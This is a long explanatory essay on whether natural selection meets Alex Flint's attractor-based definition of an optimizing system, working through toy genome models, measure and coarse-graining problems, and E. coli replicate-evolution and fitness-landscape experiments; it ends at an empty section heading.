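# Is evolution an optimizer? How the choice of state space, target set and timescale decides the answer under attractor definitions

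## What does it mean to define optimization by attractors?

Natural selection changes populations over generations because the types that leave more offspring become more common. The results, such as eyes and wings, often look fitted to a purpose, and people commonly describe evolution as a process that optimizes. Whether they are right depends on how optimization is defined. In computer science, an optimization algorithm is a program that finds, at least approximately, the input that makes a chosen quantity largest or smallest. Evolution has no programmer and no written objective, so a definition that covers it must rest on how a system behaves. Attractor definitions count a system as optimizing if it moves from a wide range of starting states into a small set of end states and returns there after a disturbance. Their vocabulary comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things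 that change over time according to rules.

### States, basins and attractors

Suppose we describe a shallow lake by two numbers, the mass of plants rooted on the bottom and the mass of algae floating in the water. The lake's state is the value of both numbers at one moment. Its state space is the set of all pairs it could possibly have, which we can draw as a flat sheet with plants along one edge and algae along the other. As the numbers change over the weeks, they trace a path across the sheet, called a trajectory. *Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability* (Rossi, Budzinski and colleagues, 2023) defines a dynamical system more generally as a set of variables together with the rules for how they change, with a state space that has one dimension for each variable.

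Ecologists have proposed that lakes of this kind settle into one of two conditions, as Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026) recount in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems*. In one, plants keep the water clear by holding down sediment and suppressing algae. In the other, dense algae shade out the plants and keep the water murky. Some researchers doubt that real lakes have two lasting conditions and attribute the observed shifts to passing dynamics or outside disturbances, but the two-condition model is simple and adequate here.

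In the model, each condition is an attractor, a set of states that the lake approaches from nearby states. The basin of attraction of the clear condition is the set of all starting states from which the lake ends up clear, and the murky condition has its own basin. A perturbation is a change imposed on the state from outside. If swans eat a few of the plants, the lake is still in the clear basin and the plants grow back. If a storm tears out most of them, the state may cross into the murky basin, and the lake then turns murky and stays that way.

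A system's state x changes at the rate dx/dt = f(x). A resting point x̄ is a state where f(x̄) = 0. It is locally stable if every trajectory that starts close enough to x̄ converges to it. Its basin is the set of all starting states x(0) whose trajectories converge to x̄.

Two complications matter for evolution. First, Paige and colleagues stress that stability holds only relative to a class of perturbations. Their example is a community from which some species is missing. If no individuals can arrive from elsewhere, the absence lasts, and a field observer may call it stable. If the arrival of a few individuals counts as a perturbation, and those few multiply, the same absence is unstable. In an evolving population, a mutation can play the same role as the new arrivals. Second, Rossi and colleagues explain that a system under constant random disturbance never comes to rest at an attractor.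 It moves around near the attractor, possibly for a very long time, until a series of disturbances happens to push it into another basin.

### Flint's definition

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), the AI safety researcher Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a target set of states from any state in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps tending toward the same target set despite perturbations. (Flint writes "configuration space" for state space.) The target set must be small compared with the basin. A rock on a beach stays a rock, but it is not an optimizing system because it does not move from a wide range of states into a narrow one. The target set can contain many states, and a perturbation may change which of them the system reaches, as long as it still reaches one.

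Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, objected in a review published with the essay that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a system that stays inside the basin after a push will still reach the target by the definition of a basin. That is correct only if the state includes everything a perturbation can change. If the lake is described only by its masses of plants and algae, fertilizer washing in from a farm doesn't change the state that day, yet enough of it can eliminate the clear-water attractor. Any workable description of an evolving population also leaves out a great deal, so the clause is worth keeping.

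Flint's main illustration is a short program that computes the square root of two. It holds a running estimate x, which starts at 1.0, and it tries to make the quantity (x² − 2)² as small as possible. That quantity is zero when x² = 2. At each step the program computes the slope of the quantity at the current estimate, which is 4x(x² − 2), and moves the estimate downhill by one thousandth of the slope. This procedure is gradient descent, which also underlies the training of neural networks. Multiplied out, each step replaces x with

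x(1.008 − 0.004x²).

The estimate goes from 1.0 to 1.004, and then to about 1.008. It rises more slowly as it nears 1.41421356…, where the slope is zero. The loop ends when the slope is smaller than a hundred-millionth, after roughly 1,300 steps, with the estimate less than a billionth from the true root.

If someone pauses the program halfway and overwrites the estimate with another number, the next step computes the slope at the new number and moves downhill from there. The run may take longer, but, given time to converge fully, it ends at the same answer it would have reached without the change. Most software would give a wrong answer or crash if someone changed a variable while the code was using it. Flint takes recovery from such changes as the mark of an optimizing system.

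The recovery has limits, which one can work out from the formula for a single step.

| Estimate overwritten with | What happens next |
|---|---|
| 5 | Falls to 4.54, then 4.20, and on down to √2 |
| −1 | Moves to −1.004 and on to −√2 |
| 0 | The slope is zero, so the program stops and returns 0 |
| 20 | Overshoots to −11.84, then settles at −√2 |
| 25 | Jumps to −37.3, then to about 170, and grows until the computer can no longer represent it |

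Flint gives the set of starting states as every number the computer can represent, which is too broad for this code. Positive estimates up to about 15.9 lead to √2, except for a sliver next to zero where the program halts at once. Between about 15.9 and 22.4, the steps overshoot zero and the estimate can end at either root. Estimates above about 22.4 or below about −22.4 diverge. The basin is still vastly larger than the target, so the program qualifies as an optimizer, but the result in the −1 row depends on the target set. If the target is √2 alone, overwriting the estimate with −1 makes the program fail, but if the target includes both square roots of two, the same run is a successful recovery, even though the code and arithmetic are identical.

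The program also recovers from changes to only one variable. If the part of memory that holds its instructions is scrambled, the estimate will not recover. Flint therefore treats robustness as a matter of degree, measured by how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb and how large they can be. A second measure is retargetability, which is how easily a small change gives the system a different target set. For example, changing the 2 in the program to a 3 makes the estimate converge to the square root of three.

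### Improbable outcomes and whole systems

An older definition, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), starts from the outcome that actually occurred. It assumes that we know the preference ordering of an agent or process, which ranks outcomes from worse to better, and that we have a measure, which assigns sizes to sets of outcomes. If outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one make up a share s of all possible outcomes, the optimization power is log₂(1/s) bits. A share of one in a million gives about 20 bits, and one in a trillion gives about 40.

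We can score the square-root program the same way, by ranking the numbers between 0 and 10 by their closeness to √2 and treating intervals of equal length as equally probable. The program halts within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the root. A number drawn at random would do as well about once in eight billion draws, so the program scores 33 bits. A program that stores the digits 1.414213562 in a variable and then prints them gets essentially the same score, but if its variable is overwritten before it prints, it prints the wrong number. The two definitions disagree about this second program because Yudkowsky's bits depend on where a process ended, while Flint's test depends on what would have happened from other starting points.

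Yudkowsky knew that the score alone proves little. Any particular string of 30 coin flips has odds of about one in a billion, and one could always say afterwards that some mind had wanted exactly that string. He therefore requires that attributing preferences make the whole description of events shorter, and that no simpler account do the job as well. For example, a coin that always lands heads can be explained without preferences. On this view, optimization is the better explanation when someone can disturb a system enough to lose track of its intermediate steps and still predict its narrow final outcome. This is close to Flint's robustness, although Yudkowsky's criterion concerns what an observer can predict, while Flint's concerns how the system moves.

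Yudkowsky's ordering belongs to some agent or process that does the optimizing. Flint judges the whole system instead, for two reasons. First, looking at only one part would leave the analysis incomplete. The number in the computer's memory does nothing by itself, and only the running machine that contains it tends to approach √2. Second, many systems, unlike a robot moving a vase, do not divide into an optimizer and something it works on. A tree grows toward its full size and can sprout again after someone cuts through its trunk, yet no one part makes the rest grow. Even its DNA does not fit that role, because every cell carries a copy, changing a few copies would hardly alter the tree's growth, and DNA can do nothing without the cell's machinery.

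Flint also addresses a puzzle from Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, about whether a person's liver is an optimizer of their income, since they would stop earning money without it. Flint replies that the person and the economy together are an optimizing system, and that the question about the liver has no answer, just as nobody can say whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

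Evolution resembles the tree in this respect. Organisms are born, compete, breed and die, and their environment affects which ones do so and when, but no separate component does the selecting. So under Flint's definition, we judge a population together with its environment.

The field has not settled on how to use these terms. Dovetail's *Optimization*, an overview by a group that studies the theory of agents, calls a system optimizing if its trajectory climbs a given ordering of states, with no target set. It uses "optimizer" for the region of the system that can be credited with the climb. Kosoy also found grading states more natural for agents than dividing them into target and non-target. The difference will matter for fitness because fitness comes in degrees.

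### One population, four descriptions

Natural selection occurs when individuals in a population vary, offspring tend to inherit their parents' variations, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The variants that reproduce more then become more common. Mutation, a change in the genetic material, keeps supplying new variants. Chance also changes how common each variant is, most strongly in small populations. Biologists call this genetic drift.

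Take a flask of sugar solution with two types of bacteria, A and B, and suppose that a cell of type A leaves on average 1.1 descendants for each one that a cell of type B leaves. If A makes up a fraction p of the population now, then in the next generation, leaving out mutation and drift, it makes up

p′ = 1.1p / (1.1p + 1 − p).

The ratio of A to B grows by a tenth every generation. Starting from 1 per cent, type A reaches half the population in about 48 generations and 99 per cent in about 96. If the state is just p and the target is a population almost entirely of type A, this flask meets Flint's definition. It approaches p = 1 from any mixture that contains some A. If someone kills most of the A cells, their share climbs back, but if someone kills all of them, it recovers only if a mutation produces type A again. This is the same problem as the missing species in the lakes.

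Real populations contain far more than two types, and biologists describe them in several ways. The genotype is an organism's genetic sequence. A stretch of DNA only 1,000 letters long, with four possible letters at each place, has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰², so a state space of genotypes is enormous. The phenotype is an organism's observable traits, which for a bacterium might include its size, shape and how fast it takes in sugar. Ecological function is what an organism or community does in its environment, such as consuming the sugar and releasing a waste product that another type can feed on. Fitness is a type's expected contribution to the next generation, and mean fitness, its average over the population, is a single number.

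These descriptions group states in different ways. Many genotypes produce the same phenotype, partly because different three-letter sequences of DNA can encode the same amino acid. Cells with quite different structures can consume the same sugar, and organisms with almost nothing in common can have equal fitness. A description that treats many detailed states as one is a coarse-graining, and it can make different end states count as the same one. For example, two populations of cells might start from the same culture and, a year later, both grow a third faster than their ancestors, but through different mutations. A description that records only growth rate puts both populations in the same state, even though their DNA has diverged.

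Flint does not say which of these records should count. The essay mentions natural selection by name only in its discussion of the tree, as the process that may have produced the tree, and sets it aside because it does not drive that one tree's growth. Elsewhere Flint refers in passing to life on Earth as an optimizing system, without specifying its target set or applying the test used on the square-root program and the tree. Whether an evolving population passes that test is therefore still an open question, and the answer seems to depend on whether one describes the population by its genotypes, phenotypes, ecological functions or fitness.

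## What must an observer choose before the definition gives a verdict?

The flask of bacteria met Flint's definition only after we chose to describe it by the share of type A and to make a population almost entirely of type A the target. The definition leaves five choices to the observer: the state space, the target set, the measure that gives sets of states their sizes, the perturbations the system must withstand, and the horizon (how long to watch). The system's dynamics then determine which states belong to the basin. Changing any one of these choices can reverse the verdict.

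### Five inputs

Flint's clearest example of a system that does not optimize is a billiard table with the balls in motion. If someone moves one ball, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement, so *The ground of optimization* concludes that there is no target set toward which they move despite perturbations. That holds for any particular arrangement, but friction brings the balls to rest from every moving state, even if someone moves one of them. The table therefore meets the definition if the state includes speeds as well as positions and the target is the set of all states in which every ball is still. An observer who records only positions cannot define that target, so the verdict depends on the choice of state space as well as the target set.

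A perturbation comes from outside the system, so which changes count as perturbations depends partly on where the observer draws the system's boundary. Flint rejects a satellite in orbit because a nudge leaves it in a new orbit. A satellite with thrusters that correct its course returns to its old orbit and passes if the thrusters are part of the system, but if they aren't, their firing is an outside disturbance. A low satellite without thrusters also passes if the target is wreckage on the ground, because thin air slows it until it falls. The essay later uses a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into, but this fits only if something corrects the orbit. Even with an agreed boundary, the observer must choose which perturbations to consider. Flint's ball in a valley still reaches the bottom after a push, but not if someone reshapes it into a cube.

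The horizon can be too short or too long. If type A starts at 1 per cent of the flask, it makes up only about 6 per cent after 20 generations, and an observer who stopped there would not see it take over. An observer who waited for months might find the sugar gone and the cells dead. Flint accepts that any sealed system eventually decays into a uniform gas, and suggests either assuming an outside source of power or judging the system only up to a stated time T. *Defining optimization*, a companion page to Dovetail's overview, similarly says that ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread over the whole state space, can optimize only for a while.

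That leaves the measure. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, gives the mathematical definition: a measure assigns every set of states a size that is never negative, gives the empty set size zero, and gives several non-overlapping sets together the sum of their sizes. A great many rules satisfy these conditions. Once we have picked one and called it μ, we can express how small a target is in bits:

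bits = log₂( μ(basin) / μ(target) ).

At zero bits the target fills the basin, and each additional bit halves the fraction of the basin it fills. The formula is close to Yudkowsky's, but it compares a target with a basin, while Yudkowsky compares an actual outcome with all possible outcomes.

### A genome with ten sites

Suppose a genome has ten sites, each holding a 0 or a 1, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 genotypes. Let the phenotype be the number of ones, which gives eleven phenotypes, from zero to ten. At each step a mutation flips one site at random, and selection keeps the change only if it brings the number of ones closer to five. Every genome then ends up with exactly five ones, so all 1,024 genotypes are in the basin.

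Of the 1,024 genotypes, 252 have five ones. The target is log₂(1,024/252), or about 2.0 bits, if every genotype counts equally, but log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, if each of the eleven phenotypes counts equally.

An observer could choose a single genotype, such as 1111100000, as the target. That would be a 10-bit target, but genomes in the model don't converge on it, because each stops at the first genotype with five ones that it reaches. Suppose a genome has stopped at 1111100000 and an experimenter changes one of its ones to a zero. Flipping any of its six zeros now restores the count to five, but only one of those flips restores the original genotype. The genome therefore always recovers if the target is five ones, but fails five times out of six if the target is 1111100000.

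"Five ones" is a set containing one phenotype, but it is also a set of 252 genotypes, so it can be chosen as a target without using phenotypes at all. The genotype space has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of states, almost none of which anyone would think to name. Describing the genome by its number of ones leaves only 2¹¹, or 2,048, sets. Changing the state space therefore changes which targets seem natural. It also tends to change the measure, because people are inclined to give equal weight to whatever states they are using.

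The table gives the size of four targets in bits, assuming for each that every genotype leads to it. The last column weights each genotype by how often mutation alone would produce it in the long run, assuming a one is nine times as likely to mutate to a zero as a zero is to a one.

| Target | Genotypes count equally | Phenotypes count equally | Weighted by biased mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five ones | 2.0 | 3.5 | 9.4 |
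| Four, five or six ones | 0.6 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Ten ones | 10.0 | 3.5 | 33.2 |
| The genotype 1111100000 | 10.0 | cannot be expressed | 17.4 |

In the second row, the verdict could depend on whether the observer counts genotypes or phenotypes. Genotypes with four, five or six ones make up 672 of the 1,024, too many to call a small part of the basin, but they cover only three of the eleven phenotypes.

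If an observer weights phenotypes equally, random drift can look like a return to a narrow target. Without selection, every mutation stays and sites flip at random in both directions equally often. A genome that starts with ten ones soon drifts toward five, and it spends about two thirds of its time between four and six because most genotypes are there. If someone resets it to ten ones, it drifts back. Chakraborty describes the same effect with a box of 100 coins that all start as heads. Shaking the box moves them to a roughly even mix, because about 10²⁹ arrangements have exactly 50 heads and only one has 100. An observer who weights each number of heads equally would see the box returning to a narrow target. Flint avoids this result for the universe as a whole, but only by counting detailed configurations, almost all of which belong to the most disordered states, instead of large-scale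 conditions.

Counting genotypes equally can also mislead. Under the biased mutation in the table's last column, a genome without selection spends 35 per cent of its time with no ones. That is a single genotype, so counting scores it at 10 bits, yet mutation often produces it without selection. Some readers of Flint's essay therefore argued that "small" should mean improbable. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes this approach. It assumes a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing, and scores a result by the default probability of doing at least as well. For evolution, an obvious default is mutation and drift without selection. But a commenter on that post argues that finding the right default is the entire problem, and the evolutionary case supports this, because without any selection, genotypes that cannot produce a living cell would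 have to reproduce as well as the rest.

### When phenotypes have dynamics of their own

A basin of phenotypes makes sense only if the phenotype is enough to predict where a genome is heading. The phenotype is enough in the ten-site model. A genome with four ones has six zeros, so the chance that the next mutation takes it to five ones is six in ten, whichever sites hold the ones. We could therefore run the model on the number of ones alone, without tracking genotypes.

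Mathematicians call this property strong lumpability. A Markov chain is a process whose present state fixes the probabilities of the next one. It is strongly lumpable into groups of states if all the states in any one group have the same probability of moving to each of the other groups. Chakraborty's example is the Ehrenfest chain, a model of particles hopping at random between two containers. The detailed state is which container each particle is in, and the lumped state is how many particles are in the first container. With ten particles, this is the same model as our genome without selection. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) describes a related idea in terms of prediction. A coarse level is self-contained if knowing the full detailed past would not improve forecasts of the coarse future made from the coarse past.

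Most coarse-grainings of a Markov chain lack this property, as *Software in the natural world* (2024) points out. It fails, for example, if site 1 mutates twice as often as each of the others. A genome with four ones then moves to five with probability 7/11 if site 1 holds a zero, but 6/11 if it holds a one. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) shows that in such a case no single set of transition probabilities between groups is right for every starting state. One set may still be nearly right, and *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026) finds that the lumped chain gets closer to exact as the states within a group behave more alike.

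For Flint's definition, it is enough that genotypes with the same phenotype either all reach the target set or all fail to, which is a weaker condition than exact lumpability. Even with the fast-mutating site, every genome eventually reaches five ones, so all eleven phenotypes remain in the basin.

Phenotypes might not be enough to describe the basin. Suppose a mutation can also delete a site permanently, after which it counts as a zero. A genome with no ones and ten working sites climbs to five, while a genome with no ones and four working sites gets stuck at four. Both have the same phenotype, but only the first is in the basin, so no set of phenotypes matches the basin. If deletions never occur naturally, an observer could find for years that the number of ones perfectly predicts whether a genome is in the basin, until an experimenter deleted six sites. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*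 makes the general point that a coarse description that works for a system left alone may fail when someone intervenes, which matters here because Flint's test consists of interventions.

So far we have followed one genome at a time. In a population, many genotypes coexist, and the share pᵢ of genotype i changes at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = Σⱼ pⱼMⱼᵢ + (Rᵢ − R̄)pᵢ.

The sum is the net gain from mutation, where Mⱼᵢ is the rate at which genotype j mutates into i. Rᵢ is genotype i's reproduction rate minus its death rate, and R̄ is its average over the population. Adding up this equation over all the genotypes in a group gives an equation of the same form for groups, provided that all members of a group have the same R and the same total rate of mutation into any given other group. Baake, Baake and colleagues, in *An asymptotic maximum principle for essentially linear evolution models*, group genotypes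 in this way to reduce models of whole sequences to smaller ones. *Sufficient Conditions for Coarse-Graining Evolutionary Dynamics* proves a related result for infinitely large populations under fitness-proportional selection, whatever the form of the genomes and however many parents each offspring has.

For real organisms, the condition on mutation is probably the harder one to meet, because two genotypes can produce identical organisms and still differ in what a single mutation would produce. But *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* shows that going directly to a coarse description can work even when an intermediate description does not. Fitness could therefore have simple dynamics in a population whose phenotypes do not.

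### What coarse-graining cannot add

A coarser description can make a target look narrower, as when five ones went from 2.0 bits to 3.5. A theorem called the data processing inequality shows where the extra bits came from. It concerns relative entropy, which measures in bits how far a probability distribution P departs from a reference distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂( P(x)/Q(x) ).

Suppose Q gives each of the 1,024 genotypes the same probability, and P gives the genotype 1111100000 a probability of 1. The distance between them is 10 bits. If we record only the number of ones, P gives a count of five a probability of 1, Q gives it 252/1,024, and the distance falls to 2.0 bits. The lost 8.0 bits are the information about which of the 252 genotypes with five ones it was. By the inequality, coarse-graining both distributions in the same way never increases the distance between them. *Six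 Birds* (2026) stresses that this holds whether or not the coarse description is lumpable.

*Positive-rate PCA and IPS with stationary Bernoulli measures are rapidly forgetful* (2026) derives the inequality from a chain rule. Under this rule, the distance between two distributions of genotypes equals the distance between their distributions of phenotypes plus the average distance that remains within each phenotype. Neither part can be negative, so dropping the second cannot increase the total. *Entropies associated with orbits of finite groups* (2025) sets out a similar rule for ordinary entropy. Identifying a genotype drawn at random takes 10 bits, of which the number of ones accounts for 2.7 on average and the arrangement for the other 7.3.

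The 3.5-bit figure doesn't violate the inequality, because it uses a different Q. If all genotypes have equal weight, the phenotype with five ones has a weight of 252/1,024. Getting 3.5 bits requires replacing that weight with 1/11. So when a target looks narrower under a coarser description, the observer has also changed the measure.

The inequality also applies to comparisons between two populations. Describing both more coarsely can make them look more alike but never less, so some of the similarity at coarse levels is automatic. Two genotypes drawn at random from the ten-site model are identical about 0.1 per cent of the time, but they have the same number of ones about 18 per cent of the time. When populations evolve the same phenotype through different genotypes, this is evidence of a target only if their phenotypes match more often than they would by chance.

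### Padding the state space

One reader of Flint's essay objected that the state space itself can be padded to produce any score. If we add 100 binary digits to the ten-site genome, and a rule that resets them all to zero at every step, the basin contains 2¹¹⁰ states while the target still has 252. The score rises from 2 bits to 102, though nothing about the genome or selection has changed. Padding raises the score only if the dynamics collapse the added dimensions. If the extra digits kept their starting values, they would enlarge the basin and the target by the same factor, and the score would not change.

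A careful observer could do the same by accident. Suppose someone describing the flask of bacteria also records whether the temperature at each of 1,000 points in the liquid is within a degree of room temperature. A hot or cold flask drifts to room temperature and returns there after a disturbance. If both answers count equally at each point, heat conduction adds 1,000 bits, far more than selection does.

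The same reader suggested requiring the simplest adequate state space, perhaps measured by something like Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that generates a description), but conceded that the result would probably still depend on prior assumptions. Adding irrelevant outcomes can also change scores built on preferences. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a score that uses utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is) and finds that adding an imaginary disaster with no chance of happening changes the score.

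Another complaint was that Flint never says how much smaller than the basin a target has to be. A target that leaves out only one of the 1,024 genotypes is smaller than the basin by about 0.001 bits. Flint partly answers this by treating optimization as a matter of degree and calling the universe at most an extremely weak case, but this still requires a way to measure how much smaller the target is.

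Counting fails in infinite spaces. A tiny interval contains as many real numbers as the entire number line, in the sense that we can pair them off one to one. Length is the usual substitute, but it depends on the scale. Suppose that a population of bacteria could double in anywhere from 20 to 200 minutes, and that it evolves to double in 20 to 30. On a scale of doubling time, the target covers 10 minutes out of 180, which gives 4.2 bits. On a scale of doublings per hour, the range runs from 0.3 to 3 and the target from 2 to 3, which gives 1.4 bits. Both scales are in ordinary use, and we have no better reason to give equal intervals equal weight on one than on the other.

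### Starting from atoms

Flint's essay already addresses part of this problem by requiring that analysis start from a physical system and its physical configurations. For a computer running gradient descent, Flint uses the possible arrangements of the computer's atoms as the state space, rather than the more natural choice of the numbers that the program searches through, so that the analysis covers the whole system. The rule is useful because it gives all observers the same finest state space and excludes dimensions that aren't physical. But it doesn't exclude the temperatures in the flask, because they are physical.

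The observer must choose a target, because the rule does not supply one. For the computer, Flint's target is every arrangement of atoms in which certain memory cells hold the right answer. Picking out those arrangements requires a coarse-graining: someone has to know which cells matter and how to read them, and must ignore nearly everything else about the machine. Nothing about the atoms themselves is a reason to prefer this set to, say, the set of arrangements in which the processor has cooled to room temperature.

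The measure raises a more serious problem. The standard measure for physical states is volume in the space of all the particles' positions and momenta. Chakraborty explains that, by Liouville's theorem, an isolated system that obeys classical mechanics preserves this volume, so a set of states can change shape over time but never shrinks. For every state in a basin to end up in the target, the target must have at least as much volume as the basin. If the target is two bits smaller than its basin, at most a quarter of the basin can be inside it at any one moment. By this measure, no isolated system moves from a broad basin into a small target and stays there, so even the ball in the valley doesn't meet the definition. The range of positions it could occupy narrows as it settles, but its energy turns into heat, and the atoms of the ball and the valley spread over a correspondingly larger range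 of states.

The definition compares the target with the basin, which Flint takes to be the arrangements of atoms that already contain a viable tree, even if it is only a seed. Flint's discussion obscures this by comparing full-grown trees with all the ways to arrange the same atoms in a sealed region. Full-grown trees are a tiny fraction of those arrangements, most of which are a haze of gas. But because the region is sealed, Liouville's theorem rules out any shrinkage from the basin to the target.

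An observer can avoid this problem by measuring only selected variables, such as the ball's position or the tree's height, which means choosing a coarse-graining. Or the observer can let energy in and heat out, as Flint's suggested outside power source would, although the essay defines optimizing systems as physically closed. The theorem then no longer applies to the part inside the boundary, whose volume of states can shrink. Life on Earth is such an open system, because the planet absorbs sunlight and radiates heat into space. But lava cooling into rock also loses heat and moves into a smaller volume of states. Volume alone does not distinguish selection from cooling, so a target for evolution has to be defined in terms of organisms.

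## Does evolution converge on particular genotypes?

If natural selection steered populations toward one genotype, separate populations in the same environment should end up with the same DNA, even though different mutations arise in each. Biologists can test this with replicate evolution experiments, in which they start many populations from one ancestor, keep them apart under the same conditions for hundreds or thousands of generations, and then compare the genomes.

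An experiment in which every population starts from the same genotype tests only part of what an attractor requires. It shows whether chance events during the run change the outcome, but gives little evidence of how wide the basin of attraction is. Measuring that requires varying the starting genotype.

### 115 populations in the heat

Tenaillon, Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues ran the largest early experiment of this kind, reported in *The Molecular Diversity of Adaptive Convergence* (2012). They grew 115 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* for 2,000 generations at 42.2 °C, the highest temperature at which the populations could persist. The ancestor came from the long-term *E. coli* experiment, where it had adapted to the same medium at 37 °C. Every population adapted, with an average final fitness of 1.42 relative to the ancestor. The team then sequenced one clone from each population.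 They excluded one population with faulty DNA repair, found about 11 mutations per genome in the other 114, and measured how much each pair of populations had in common.

| What counts as the same change | Average overlap between two populations |
|---|---|
| The same mutation | 2.6% |
| A mutation in the same gene | 20.2% |
| A mutation in the same operon (neighbouring genes that the cell switches on together) | 24.5% |
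| A mutation in the same functional unit, such as one protein complex | 31.5% |

Pairs of populations shared less than one mutation on average, so no single sequence was the target. But if the target is a mutation in *rpoB* or *rpoC* (genes for the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA) or in *rho* (a gene for a protein that ends the copying), all 114 populations reached it. These genes make up about 0.2 per cent of the genome, so eleven mutations scattered at random would hit one of them only about 2 per cent of the time, which makes this a target of about 5.5 bits. The target was chosen after seeing the results, but the probability that all 114 populations would hit it by chance, about 0.02^114, is far too small for that choice to explain the result.

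Some overlap at coarse levels is expected by chance, so the table needs a baseline. Because *E. coli* has roughly 4,000 genes, two sets of eleven random mutations would overlap by about 0.3 per cent when counted by gene. They would overlap by about one in a million when counted by exact mutation. The observed overlap is about 70 times chance for genes and many thousands of times chance for exact mutations. Convergence therefore looks stronger at the gene level when measured by raw overlap, but weaker when measured relative to chance.

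Populations can have mutations in the same gene without sharing the same mutation, as happened with *ybaL*. It mutated in 65 populations. Some mutations changed a single amino acid, while others shifted the gene's reading frame or deleted the gene. Losing the gene's function probably helps in the heat, and many different mutations can cause that loss. Once the function is lost, a second mutation in the gene adds little benefit, and no population had two. More surprisingly, Tenaillon and colleagues saw the same pattern in six genes that maintain the cell's rod shape, although none of those genes had stopped working. One helpful mutation seems to make many alternatives useless or harmful. The team estimated from how rarely the same point mutation recurred that at least 850 sites could have produced a beneficial one.

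The populations also adapted in at least two different ways. Those with a mutation in *rho* tended not to have one in *rpoB* or *rpoC*. The two groups differed in which other genes had mutated, but their average fitness was the same.

### Measuring the basins

Measuring a basin directly requires the fitness of every genotype. That is impossible for a whole genome, but Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, measured nearly all the variants of nine DNA letters in *folA*, the *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They grew the variants together in the drug, sequenced the mixture before and after, and calculated each variant's fitness from the change in its share. This gave fitness values for 261,382 of the 4⁹ = 262,144 possible variants.

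The result is a fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every genotype and specifies which genotypes are one mutation apart. A peak is a genotype fitter than every genotype one mutation away. Selection alone cannot move a population off a peak, so theorists had long worried that populations would get stuck on low peaks. This landscape has 514 peaks, of which only 74 are high, but when Papkou and colleagues simulated a million populations starting from random variants, 76.5 per cent reached a high peak.

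The reason is that the high peaks have much larger basins. A peak's basin is the set of variants from which it can be reached by mutations that each raise fitness. A typical low peak can be reached from 28 variants, and a typical high one from 69 per cent of the landscape. All the high peaks have one of two chemically similar amino acids at the same position in the enzyme, and most successful routes begin by acquiring one of them.

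These basins overlap because Papkou and colleagues counted every variant that *might* end up on a given peak. Under the definition used so far, a basin contains only the states that do end up in an attractor, so two basins cannot share a state. Nearly half of the variants have uphill routes to all 74 high peaks. When Papkou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from the same variant, the runs typically ended on about 30 different high peaks, and the most common endpoint accounted for only 36 per cent of runs on average.

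Stadler, in *Fitness Landscapes*, keeps basins separate with a stricter rule, under which each genotype always moves to its best neighbour. Each starting genotype then leads to one optimum, unless two neighbours tie for best. Real populations don't follow this rule, because the beneficial mutation that happens to arise and spread may not be the best one available.

The *folA* landscape does well on Flint's test if the target is the set of all 74 high peaks, but fails if the target is a single one, because very few starting variants lead reliably to any particular peak. About 104,500 variants have routes to more than one high peak, so the set is about 10.5 bits smaller than its basin, and populations with a route to a high peak nearly always take one. A population moved a few letters off its peak would probably reach a high peak again, though perhaps a different one.

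Even here the result depends on the state space. The shared basin covers 77 per cent of the landscape, but that landscape leaves out almost half of the possible variants, mainly those that have a broken enzyme and whose neighbours all do too. If we count all 262,144 variants, the basin covers only 40 per cent. The landscape also covers only nine of the genome's about 4.6 million letters, all in one gene, and applies to one dose of one drug.

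### Targets that are networks

A population can often keep changing without losing fitness, rather than stopping at a peak as we have assumed so far. A neutral network is a set of genotypes with equal fitness in which a population can get from any genotype to any other by single mutations without leaving the set. Selection favors none of these genotypes over the others, so the population drifts among them.

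The genetic code makes such networks common. The three amino acids that the nine letters of *folA* normally encode can be written in 4, 2 and 6 ways, which gives 48 sequences for the same piece of protein. Single-letter changes can turn any of these sequences into any other without altering the protein at any step. If all 48 are equally fit, they form a neutral network, and a population that starts on one will eventually move to another. The ten-site genome from the previous section has 252 equally good genotypes but no such network, because flipping any one site changes the number of ones. A genome therefore stays at the first of these genotypes it reaches.

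How fast does a population drift? Suppose a site mutates at rate μ in each of N cells. Each generation then brings Nμ new neutral mutations at that site. Each has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over the population, so neutral changes take over at the rate

Nμ × 1/N = μ,

whatever the population size. Papkou and colleagues use a rate of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per letter per generation for *E. coli*. Across the whole genome that is about one change in a thousand generations, even if every letter were neutral. The populations in the heat had time for about two such changes, and they had eleven. Most of their differences must therefore come from having found different *beneficial* mutations, which fits Tenaillon and colleagues' estimate that about 80 per cent of the point mutations that altered proteins or fell between genes were helpful. Neutral drift would matter more in a longer run. Lobkovsky and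 Koonin (2012), in *Replaying the Tape of Life*, a review of how predictable evolution is, think that a substantial majority of the mutations that have taken over in nature are probably neutral or nearly so.

A single sequence on a neutral network is a poor candidate for an attractor, because the population will leave it without any outside disturbance. The whole network can still qualify, and a network of 48 sequences out of 262,144 would be a 12-bit target.

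A network has no sharp boundary, however, because selection outweighs drift only when a difference in fitness is larger than about 1/N, where N is the population size. Two genotypes can therefore be equivalent in a population of a thousand but not in one of a hundred million. For this reason, Papkou and colleagues treated even silent mutations, which leave the protein unchanged, as possibly affecting fitness. Their experiment could not reliably detect fitness differences below 5 per cent. When they counted these differences as neutral, simulated populations still reached the high peaks, but by longer routes.

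### When the same sequence does return

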